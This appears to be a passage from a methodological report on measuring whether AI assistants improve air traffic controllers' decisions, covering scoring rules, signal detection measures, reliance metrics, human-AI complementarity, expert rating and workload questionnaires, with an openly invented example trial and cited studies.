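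Controllers don't work from a payoff table, and it would be strange to give them one. They learn much of what it would contain from their procedures and training, and they know from years of handling traffic how often conflicts develop. The criticism also applies most to claims that operators are biased. It applies less to a comparison of sessions with and without the assistant, because a vague briefing affects both. But a vague briefing can still do serious harm in a small trial. If four of the twelve controllers put direct routes first and the other eight put wide spacing first, the difference in goals will look like a difference in skill. The planners should therefore tell everyone the order of priorities, for example separation first, then the agreed exit level, then fuel. For each scenario they should also write down the possible instructions and what the screen shows at the moment of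 the scored decision.

The assistant may change the best attainable choice. If the radar already shows everything that matters, a perfect controller would do equally well with or without the assistant, which can only save effort or prevent lapses. If the assistant uses a wind forecast that the controller can't see, a perfect controller would do better with the assistant. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating an ideal decision-maker before the trial, with and without the extra information. The difference between the two results is the most that the information itself could add.

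Operators may make a poor choice because they start with a wrong idea of how common conflicts are, misread the display, give new information the wrong weight, or understand the situation but still pick a poor action. Asking them after the decision how likely the two aircraft were to lose separation if nobody had acted helps to tell these errors apart. Graders can score the answer *p* by its squared error, (*p* − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the aircraft would have lost separation and 0 if not. Under this rule, called the Brier score, operators do best on average by stating the probability they believe. A probability also gives graders more information than a yes or no, which helps when there are few decisions to score.

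### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

Hullman and colleagues argue for grading a choice by what the person could have known. In their example, someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast says rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. In their flight problem, booking is the right choice when the chance of delay is 20 per cent, because its expected score is 0.2, against −0.24 for declining. A grader who looked only at outcomes would mark that choice wrong whenever the flight was delayed, about one time in five.

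In air traffic control, by contrast, outcomes can make poor decisions look good, because they are nearly always fine. A controller may overlook two converging aircraft that then pass six miles apart because one happened to climb quickly, and would get full marks if graded by the closest approach.

With a simulator, the planners can save the traffic at the moment of the scored decision, apply the controller's instruction, and run the next ten minutes 1,000 times with different winds, climb rates and pilot delays. An instruction that keeps the aircraft apart in 998 runs is sound, but one that does so in only 930 is not, even if the run that the controller saw ended safely. The planners have to set the pass mark and the range of variation beforehand, and the quality of the scores depends on how well the simulator reproduces real variation. Where no such simulator exists, two or three experienced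 controllers can write the answer key. They should see only what was on the screen at the time, because people who know how a case ended find it hard to ignore the outcome.

### Accuracy, cost and skill

Accuracy is the number of correct decisions divided by the number of scored decisions. In the invented trial it is 67/96, or 69.8 per cent, without the assistant and 75/96, or 78.1 per cent, with it. Accuracy works well when decisions are clearly acceptable or unacceptable and mistakes are about equally serious. It is a poor measure when some mistakes are much worse than others, because a needless turn that burns some fuel counts the same as an instruction that puts two aircraft on course to collide.

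For mistakes of unequal seriousness, graders can use a cost-weighted loss:

loss = (*c*₁*n*₁ + *c*₂*n*₂ + …) / *N*

Here *n*₁ is the number of mistakes of the first kind, *c*₁ is the penalty for each, and *N* is the number of decisions. A lower loss is better. Setting the penalties is the hard part, because there is no standard value for a near miss. The people who run the centre can usually say that one mistake is much worse than another, and perhaps that it is at least five times worse, but they can rarely be more precise. It is therefore better to report the loss for a range of penalty ratios than for a single one.

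A skill score places a result between a reference and the best attainable:

skill = (score − reference) / (best − reference)

A skill score is 0 for somebody who only matches the reference, 1 for the best attainable performance, and negative for anybody below the reference. With unassisted accuracy as the reference and 100 per cent as the best, the invented assistant raised accuracy by 8.3 of a possible 30.2 points. Its skill score is therefore 0.28, meaning it closed about a quarter of the gap. The same 8.3-point gain from 90 per cent would score 0.83. This makes skill scores useful for comparing scenario sets or centres of unequal difficulty.

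The result depends heavily on the reference. If the reference is the assistant's own score of 75 per cent, the controllers' skill falls to 0.125. Another sensible reference is a person who knows only how common each kind of situation is and always gives the most likely answer. If the answer key shows that even an ideal controller could get only 95 per cent right, the first figure rises from 0.28 to 0.33. Ratios like these also become very unstable when the reference is close to the best possible score, so the plain scores should always appear next to them.

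When one decision shapes the next, scoring each separately makes little sense. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a wildfire-containment game and scored each game by its total reward, with later steps counting slightly less. An AI agent helped by limiting players' choice of burning areas to those it rated close to its top choice. Players did about 30 per cent better with this help than without it, and over 2 per cent better than the agent alone. A total score would suit half an hour of free-running traffic, where an early instruction affects everything afterwards. But it gives only one number per run, while the invented trial gets eight from each session.

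### Detection and false alarms

When an assistant mainly helps people notice problems, graders need two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of real problems on which the operator acted, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless situations in which the operator acted. An assistant that makes operators more inclined to act raises both.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell real problems from harmless situations from the readiness to act:

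sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination. A negative *c* means the person acts readily, and a positive *c* means the person holds back.

Suppose a controller acts on 80 per cent of real conflicts and 20 per cent of harmless crossings. That gives a *d*′ of 1.68 and a *c* of 0. With an assistant, the same controller acts on 90 per cent of conflicts and 34 per cent of harmless crossings. The hit rate has risen by 10 points, but *d*′ is practically unchanged at 1.69, while *c* has dropped to −0.43. The controller has become more willing to intervene but no better at telling conflicts from harmless crossings, and a supervisor's instruction to intervene more often could have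 had the same effect.

Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity" and 1 − *F* "specificity". *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies in which clinicians read images. The clinicians' sensitivity was 0.66 alone and 0.79 with AI, and their specificity was 0.82 alone and 0.87 with AI. Because both figures are higher with AI, a greater readiness to report cancer can't explain the difference. But the review found that the overall difference was not statistically significant.

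*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) applied the method to spoken alerts under time pressure. In the experiment, 114 online participants watched 24 changing readings from four drones and clicked on any that became critical. Each of the 20 scenes lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. One assistant announced every problem in full, in order, until it ran out of time. The other shortened its alerts about problems that the participant already expected, and used the time saved to mention others. Participants caught 85.8 per cent of problems with the second assistant and 78.5 per cent with the first. Their discrimination was also significantly better with the second. Their readiness to click did not shift significantly (*p* = 0.064), but the result is close enough to the usual threshold that some shift may well have occurred.

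Das and colleagues also asked participants after each scene which readings had become critical, and found no overall difference between the two assistants. People had acted on more problems without better understanding what had happened. A controller about to hand a sector over to a colleague also needs that understanding, so a trial might have to score it separately.

Signal detection measures, such as sensitivity (*d*′) and response bias (*c*), need more decisions than a small trial may provide. A controller who catches all four conflicts in a session has a hit rate of 1, for which *z* is infinite, so neither measure has a finite value. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the total numbers of conflicts and non-conflicts, but with only four conflicts the results depend a lot on the correction. Estimating *d*′ and *c* for the whole group is safer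 than averaging twelve imprecise individual values.

### Time to a correct action

Average reaction times can mislead because they usually leave out the problems that nobody dealt with. Suppose a controller working alone resolves six of ten conflicts, each after 20 seconds, and never resolves the other four. With an assistant, the same controller resolves the same six after 20 seconds each and three of the four harder ones after 50 seconds each. The average time to resolve a conflict has risen from 20 to 30 seconds, although the controller did better on three conflicts and no worse on the rest.

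One remedy is to count every unresolved conflict as taking 60 seconds, the deadline here, and average over all ten. The controller then averages 36 seconds alone and 33 with the assistant. Another is to report the share of conflicts resolved by each point in time. Das and colleagues instead modelled the chance that a still-uncaught problem would be caught in each short interval, which also keeps missed problems in the analysis.

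Response times also depend on when timing starts. In the drone experiment, participants reached the right reading about half a second sooner after a shortened alert than after a full one when timed from the start of the alert. When timed from the end of the alert, they were about 0.6 seconds slower, because they had to work out what the shortened alert referred to. For safety, timing should start when the problem becomes visible, so that it includes the time the assistant spends talking.

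A faster decision isn't always better, because a controller may be right to wait and see whether a climb will solve the problem. In the invented trial, graders could check whether each controller gave a correct instruction in time for it to work, and use speed only to rank those who did.

### Following advice and following it well

Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments intended to measure this ability and finds little agreement on how to measure it. The review distinguishes eight combinations of the operator's first judgement, the advice and the final decision.

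| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the operator |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The operator resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | The operator didn't need the advice |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The operator abandoned a right answer that the advice supported |
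| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The advice failed to help, or confirmed a mistake |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The operator rethought and recovered |

Two ratios summarise the first four rows. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of final decisions that were right when the operator's first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share that were right when the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. Both should be high. If first judgements in the invented trial had matched the unassisted results, only 21 decisions would have counted towards one ratio and 16 towards the other.

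To calculate these ratios, researchers have to record a first judgement, and 20 of the 22 experiments did so by having people decide before they saw the advice. Deciding first changes the task, because people have already thought about the problem and may defend their answer against both good and bad advice. The order of work can also affect performance. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that clinicians did better when they considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed over to the other. A controller with a minute to act often has no time for two decisions. In a crossover, the unassisted session shows how often the same controllers make mistakes in similar traffic. That error rate replaces the first judgement for the group, but not for any single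 decision.

Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, which does not measure skill. In the invented trial, a controller who accepted every recommendation would agree with the assistant 100 per cent of the time but be right only 75 per cent of the time. A perfect controller would agree 75 per cent of the time, but so would one who accepted three in four recommendations at random. The second controller would be right in only about 63 per cent of cases, even if every rejection of wrong advice led to a correct instruction. An assistant that raises agreement is therefore more persuasive, but not necessarily more useful.

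Raw counts of over-reliance can also mislead. The assisted controllers made 14 incorrect decisions in the 24 scenarios with wrong advice, and counting all of them as over-reliance gives a rate of 58 per cent. But they made 8 mistakes in the corresponding scenarios without assistance, so the advice probably accounts for only about six mistakes. Some of the 14 decisions may not have followed the advice.

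Following wrong advice can be a good decision. If an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time and the controller cannot check its advice before the deadline, accepting the advice may be the best available choice, even when the advice turns out to be wrong. Counting that choice as over-reliance would mean judging it by its outcome. Planted errors are a fair test of over-reliance only if a careful operator could spot them in time from what is on the screen.

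### How often the assistant must be right

The invented assistant adds 19.4 points to accuracy where its advice is right and takes away 25 where it is wrong, so it has to be right about 56 per cent of the time for the controllers to break even. Most products would clear that bar easily, which is partly why the calculation needs costs. If mistakes in the wrong-advice scenarios cost *k* times as much as the others, the share of right advice needed to break even, *p*, becomes

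*p* = 25*k* / (19.4 + 25*k*).

At *k* = 10 it rises to 93 per cent. Such a ratio is plausible, because assistants may well fail most often in unusual traffic, where a mistake leaves less room for recovery.

Suppose the assistant will be right 95 per cent of the time in service, and controllers respond to right and wrong advice as they did in the trial. Unassisted accuracy is 0.95 × 70.8 + 0.05 × 66.7, or 70.6 per cent. Assisted accuracy is 0.95 × 90.3 + 0.05 × 41.7, or 87.8 per cent. The next table combines the two assumptions about accuracy with the two about cost, and adds what would happen if someone followed all the advice without reading it.

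| Loss per 100 decisions (invented trial) | Operator alone | Operator with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right 75%, all mistakes cost 1 | 30 | 22 | 25 |
| Advice right 75%, mistakes where advice is wrong cost 10 | 105 | 153 | 250 |
| Advice right 95%, all mistakes cost 1 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Advice right 95%, mistakes where advice is wrong cost 10 | 44 | 38 | 50 |

The same 192 decisions support three different recommendations. With the trial's own mix of advice and all mistakes counted equally, controllers should use the assistant. If the more serious mistakes count ten times as much, they should switch it off. If the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time and all mistakes count equally, the controllers only make the results worse, but they improve them again when some mistakes count more than others. At that accuracy, the assistant stops being useful once the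 more serious mistakes count more than about 15 times as much as the others. The estimate of harm from wrong advice rests on just 24 decisions in each condition, so all these figures have wide intervals. Publishing only "70 per cent against 78 per cent" in effect assumes the trial's mix of advice and equally serious mistakes.

### Is the team better than its better half?

Researchers often want to know whether people and AI together outperform whichever is better alone. They call this complementarity or synergy, and measure it as

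team score − the higher of (operator alone, assistant alone).

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) applies the formula to people deciding how much stock to order with a language model's help. The team scored 0.534, about 10 per cent more than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two working alone. In the invented trial, the difference is 78.1 − 75, or 3.1 percentage points, equal to three decisions out of 96.

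Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, trace complementarity to each side's ability to correct the other's errors. By their definitions, a team beats its AI only if the people correct more mistakes than they introduce. The invented controllers were right in 10 decisions where the advice was wrong and wrong in 7 where it was right, which gives the margin of three. If the advice were right 95 per cent of the time, controllers correcting and introducing mistakes at the same rates would correct about 2 and introduce about 9 in every 100 decisions, scoring 7 points below the assistant. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found that people working with a much stronger AI may stop correcting it, which they call a dominance trap.

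The best-known evidence on complementarity comes mostly from older kinds of AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis cited earlier, pooled 370 effect sizes from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was in tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27 standard deviations). In tasks where they created something, the average difference was positive but not significant (0.19). In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in the invented trial.

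The averages combine very different results. In one experiment on identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI overall are also better at knowing when to overrule it. They found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the benefit of adding an AI may be smaller than it looks. They also note that including a person may be worthwhile despite lower average accuracy, if that person prevents rare and very serious errors. The last row of the table above shows an example.

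*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The same three researchers then built *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. By October 2026 it held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 effect sizes with an AI-only baseline, they did worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. The 2024 analysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because AI agents did the screening and extraction and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results may also not apply to control rooms, because the analysis excludes rule-based decision aids, simple predictive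 models and assistants that experimenters simulated, which probably rules out most tools for resolving conflicts between aircraft.

Two experiments suggest why complementarity is hard to achieve. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) covers 3,957 items from safety-related tasks. The AI alone was right on 65.3 per cent of them. Groups of unassisted people were right on a further 12.7 per cent where the AI was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between the two would have raised accuracy to 78.0 per cent. But people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they worked with AI assistance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which tested 122 items about which the AI was unsure, people with the best form of assistance scored 38.3 per cent and the AI alone scored 37.7 per cent, a difference of less than one item. Combining people's answers with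 the AI's afterwards was more accurate than either.

For a safety case, the more important comparison is between controllers using the assistant and controllers using their current tools. Comparing the controller and assistant together with whichever of them performs better alone matters less, because nobody is proposing to let the assistant in this invented example run a sector by itself.

### When experts give the marks

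Some qualities of a decision cannot be scored with a formula. For example, an air traffic controller's instruction can keep aircraft apart but leave the next controller with traffic that is hard to manage. To score these qualities, test planners use expert raters and have to show that different raters would give similar marks.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at NATS, the company that provides much of Britain's air traffic control. The study adapted the exams from the company's basic training course to grade AI agents that control simulated traffic by themselves. It did not test controllers who work with an assistant, but its rating method can be used for them too.

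An instructor watches a 30-minute run, grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and gives written reasons. A separate assessor reads the reports from three runs and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor may forgive a small isolated error but not a pattern of errors.

To check whether instructors scored consistently, the researchers replayed runs by human trainees and AI agents on the same simulator display. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 scenarios. The average rank correlation between pairs of instructors was 0.59, where 1 means two instructors put the runs in the same order and 0 means no relation. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Both values were far higher than those from randomly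 shuffled scores, and instructors agreed about as closely on agents as on trainees.

A correlation of 0.59 is respectable for a group and weak for a single rater. If raters' errors are independent, a standard formula estimates the reliability of an average over *m* raters from the correlation *r* between two of them:

reliability = *mr* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

This gives 0.59 for one rater, 0.74 for two, 0.81 for three and 0.91 for seven. Three raters for each of the invented trial's 24 sessions would be a sensible compromise, though it means 72 viewings by people from the same short roster. These figures may also be too high for that trial, because twelve certified controllers would probably differ much less than trainees and prototype agents, whose wide variation makes them easier to rank. Rank correlations also don't show how harshly each rater marks. One instructor can mark everyone a grade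 lower than another and still correlate with them perfectly, so each rater should score both of a controller's sessions.

Expert assessment found safety problems in two agents that would have passed a trial counting only losses of separation. Falcon, an agent that searches for efficient routes, never let two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. The assessor still graded it unsatisfactory on safety, because in several situations it had not ensured separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller gave no more of them, but some of Falcon's aircraft needed a later instruction to stay apart. Hawk, an agent built from rules that experts supplied, also maintained separation throughout its second assessment but failed on safety, with one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

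Experts' scores can also reflect a preference for familiar techniques. Carvell and colleagues explain that Hawk scored higher on controlling partly because its solutions looked like the techniques that instructors teach, while Falcon's were less familiar. An assistant that suggests unusual but sound solutions could lose marks for the same reason. Familiarity has some safety value because colleagues need to predict what a controller will do, but raters should score it separately from safety.

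Raters who know which sessions used the assistant may mark according to their opinion of AI, so researchers should keep this information from them, which is called blinding. In the invented trial, the researchers could replay only the radar picture and the controller's instructions, without the assistant's panel, and give each rater the sessions in a random order. Blinding is often incomplete because a rater may recognise the assistant's typical solution or a colleague's voice. After scoring the sessions, each rater should guess which ones were assisted. If they guess much better than chance, the researchers should treat their marks with more caution. Raters should not have trained the controllers they grade or helped to build the assistant.

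Rater training starts with a written description of each grade and a recorded example of it. Before each run, the instructors at NATS received a briefing on what to grade and what to leave out. For the invented trial, the raters could score four or five practice recordings separately, then compare their marks and discuss the differences until they agree on the rules. They would score the real sessions without conferring. Having them score two recordings again some days later, without telling them, would show whether their standards had drifted. If they disagree about a decision by more than one grade, another assessor who is also blind to the condition can settle it. The report should give the raters' level of agreement before that assessor stepped in.

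## Measuring whether the assistant is useful

An assistant that raises the share of correct decisions can still be a poor addition to a control room if reading its advice takes time away from work that isn't scored. Operators can also like an assistant that doesn't help them. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), labelling a computer mouse "AI" led people to expect better performance, but they performed no better with it.

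In *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022) recommend that evaluators show the value a system adds in the actual work. This requires evidence about the operators' results, the time and attention they give the assistant, whether they consult it when it could help, and what they think of it. Decision scores cover the results, but the other three need their own measures, all of which can be misleading.

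### Logs of consultation and override

The software can record when advice appears, when the operator opens it, whether the operator's instruction matches it, and what reason the operator gives for overriding it. This takes almost none of the operator's time and doesn't depend on their memory.

Advice helps more in some situations than in others, so the total number of consultations is not very informative. In the invented trial, the planners could rank the scenarios by how often unassisted controllers got them wrong, then compare how often assisted controllers opened the advice in the harder and easier halves. Controllers waste time if they open advice they don't need, and they miss most of the benefit if they skip it in hard traffic.

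A log can record that a panel was open, but not whether anybody read it. If the advice is always on screen, the log can't even record when the controller consulted it. When the controller's instructions match the advice, the controller may have followed it or may have already reached the same answer, as many clinicians in the trauma experiment had before any advice appeared.

Logs of assisted work also lack a comparison with unassisted work. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated time savings from 5,305 records of seven staff members using an AI coding tool. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. METR divided these estimates by the time people actually spent, which gave savings factors from about 1.5 to 13. The analyst treats these as a soft upper bound and believes the real productivity gain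 was substantially lower.

### Secondary tasks and workload ratings

Researchers can measure how much attention the main work takes by giving operators a small extra task and seeing how well they do it. The theory behind this is that people divide a limited supply of attention between tasks (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025, *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*). If the assistant saves attention, operators should do better on the extra task with it than without it.

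The choice of extra task affects the result. According to one version of the theory, two tasks interfere more when both use the same sense, so a flashing symbol would compete with written advice and a spoken question with the radio. The extra task also adds to the workload. When they get busy, some operators will drop it and others will neglect the traffic. It's safer to use a task that is already part of the work, such as answering calls from the neighbouring sector, and to tell everyone that traffic comes first.

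The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on 16 experiments, including aircraft simulations. Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original version, they also compare these six dimensions in pairs, 15 in all, and choose the one in each pair that contributes more to their workload. If *w* is the number of times they choose a dimension and *r* is its rating, then

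workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

*Weight watchers* points out a flaw in these weights. Anyone who chooses consistently must pick the six dimensions 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times, so the top one always gets a third of the weight and no two dimensions can have equal weight. Many researchers average the six ratings without weights. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two methods. Some favoured weighting, some favoured the plain average, and others found no difference. A small trial can therefore skip the weighting.

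Both totals can hide opposing changes in the individual ratings. If the assistant lowers a controller's mental demand by 20 points and raises frustration by 20, the simple average stays the same. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites an earlier warning about this. Planners should report the six ratings separately, which also helps designers find the source of a problem.

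Researchers disagree about how well the NASA-TLX questionnaire works. Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. Their own experiment found little evidence that NASA-TLX agreed with another workload questionnaire or that either detected differences of interest to designers. After two decades of its use, Hart considers NASA-TLX reliably sensitive, but concedes that when ratings don't change, it is almost impossible to tell whether the questionnaire missed an effect or there was none. She also warns that people's previous task influences their ratings, and that nobody has established a score above which workload is too high. The invented trial's controllers could first rate one light and one heavy practice scenario to give them common reference points. Even then, the ratings could support a claim that work felt easier with the assistant, but not that workload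 stayed within a safe limit.

Unanimous ratings from very few people can look more convincing than they are. In *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), all four participants reported lower workload with a tool that helped them write instructions for an AI. If each rating had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have fallen by chance one time in 16. The participants whose brain activity suggested the largest reductions in workload also tended to report the smallest reductions. Four people are too few to show which measure was wrong.

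### Freeze probes, opinion scales and debriefs

Operators who follow good advice may lose track of the situation. To check for this, researchers stop the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask questions such as which aircraft are climbing and which pair will converge next. They compare the answers with the simulator's records. The questions test what operators remember rather than what they could find with a glance, and operators who expect a freeze may start memorising the display. The interruption can also change later decisions. In the invented trial, the planners could freeze two of the eight scenarios in each session, just after the scored decision.

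These probes measure what researchers call situation awareness. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (de Winter, 2014) describes a heated debate over whether situation awareness and workload are credible scientific concepts or only folk psychology. Hart reports that some studies have found a positive correlation between the two, some a negative one, and some none. Planners can avoid much of this dispute by reporting which facts the controllers could recall.

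Usability scales record how far people agree with statements such as "the system was easy to use", and trust scales record how much they would rely on it. Both are quick and can reveal that staff will refuse to use a tool. But operators may rate an assistant highly because it is new or because they want to please the researchers. Trust also changes with experience. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) concludes that controllers continuously reassess how far they can trust their colleagues, institutions and tools, so a single score at the end of a session measures trust only at that moment. A high trust score isn't necessarily good either, because operators should trust an unreliable assistant less.

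In a structured debrief, an interviewer asks every operator the same questions in the same order, preferably while the operator watches a replay. This can reveal why someone ignored advice, which a log can't. But people forget, or give sensible reasons for choices they made without much thought. The interviewer should ask open questions before mentioning particular errors.

### Thirty-two pilots choosing where to land

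In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied diversions, in which pilots can't land at their planned destination and have to choose another airport. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, 30 of them first officers, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot spent about 90 minutes alone in a simulated Airbus A320 with a diversion tool on a tablet.

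The tool had four versions, and eight pilots used each. All four listed nearby airports with their weather, their runways and the time needed to reach them. One version offered only this list. Another also recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The continuous-support version highlighted possible problems at surrounding airports throughout the flight, so that pilots could prepare before anything went wrong, but it made no recommendations. The combined version highlighted possible problems in normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency.

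Every pilot faced the same three scenarios in the same order and thought aloud while deciding. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the tool favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sound choice. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the tool favoured Casablanca, although four pilots consulted beforehand had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. In the third, Hamburg closed while the pilot was on the way there, and the tool favoured Hanover without taking into account that other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there and fill it.

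Pilots' choices were almost the same across the versions, with 30 pilots choosing Charles de Gaulle in the first scenario and 31 choosing Casablanca in the second. The think-aloud protocols did show differences between the versions. Zhang and colleagues identified three ways of drawing up options and twelve strategies for deciding between them. In the medical emergency, pilots with recommendations alone tended to start from the tool's top airport and check for objections. Pilots with continuous support had often picked an airport for such an emergency in advance, and those with the combined version could use the recommendation to confirm their plan. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with recommendations alone, though the interval runs from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster.

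A few pilots changed the tool's criteria to see whether it would then recommend the airport they already preferred. When it did, they took that as confirmation of their choice. In a log, this would have looked like following the tool's advice.

The Hamburg scenario divided the pilots more evenly.

| Pilots' decisions when Hamburg closed | List only | Recommendations | Continuous support | Combined |
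|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Avoided Hanover for other reasons | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues counted the top row as over-reliance. Only the difference between recommendations and the plain list was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02, one-sided), and if one fewer pilot had chosen Hanover with recommendations, *p* would have been 0.06. The pilots' reasons also change the comparison. Five of eight noticed the traffic with the plain list, five with the combined version and two with recommendations alone, though others may have noticed without saying so.

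Eight pilots received recommendations alone. None of the five who considered the recommended airports thought of traffic, while two of the three who ignored the recommendations did. This is far too little evidence to estimate an effect, but it suggests how recommendations might do harm, which an average would not show.

The protocols and interviews also showed that pilots could like a feature that did not always help them. All the pilots accepted the highlights, but some with continuous support were drawn away from airports with slightly wet runways because the tool marked them in red, although they considered the runways safe. Thirty of the 32 said the tool's greatest value was its quick overview of a lot of information. The version without AI already provided that, so an airline might gain much of the benefit from a better list.

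Thinking aloud records only what people say, and it can slow them down. It also suits a pilot alone in a simulator better than a controller, who is already talking on the radio. The controllers in the invented trial could instead watch a replay straight after the session and describe what they had been thinking, but they may fill gaps in their memory with what they now know.

### Software developers who felt faster than they were

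People may also misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The clearest example comes from outside safety work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers working on software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

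The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, so they could tell which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about whether AI saved time. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct experience of the difference.

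Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. Some found that this took less effort, so they may have valued the tool even though it was slower. Researchers running a trial should therefore ask about effort and speed separately.

Some self-ratings are more reliable. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), developers' ratings of their own performance and effort tracked their measured performance about as well with AI as without it. This is compatible with METR's result, because knowing how well a task went is different from knowing how it would have gone without the tool.

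METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. More developers refused to take part than before because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once struggled to report their time.

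After this follow-up, the 19 per cent slowdown should not be cited as a finding about current tools. METR thinks that developers probably do work faster with AI now, but the new results don't show whether they have become better at judging how AI affects their speed. In a later survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median claims were that AI let them work at three times the speed but produce only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

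The invented trial avoids some of these problems because the planners choose the scenarios and the simulator records the times. Controllers could still refuse to take part if they had come to depend on the assistant, so it's best to run the comparison before the centre adopts the assistant.

### Setting benefits beside costs

The next table extends the invented trial with some further invented results.

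| Invented trial | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, all scenarios | 67 of 96 | 75 of 96 |
| Correct decisions where advice was wrong | 16 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Average time to the first instruction | 34 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Neighbouring sector's calls answered within 10 seconds | 88% | 81% |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 62 | 54 |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 35 | 43 |
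| Advice opened, harder half of scenarios | n/a | 40 of 48 |
| Advice opened, easier half of scenarios | n/a | 43 of 48 |

A single figure for usefulness depends on how the measures are weighted, and the trial can't show which weighting is right. With equal weights, the 8-point gain in correct decisions and the 7-point loss in answered calls give a net gain of 1 point, but counting calls twice gives a net loss of 6 points. There is even less basis for adding seconds to frustration scores.

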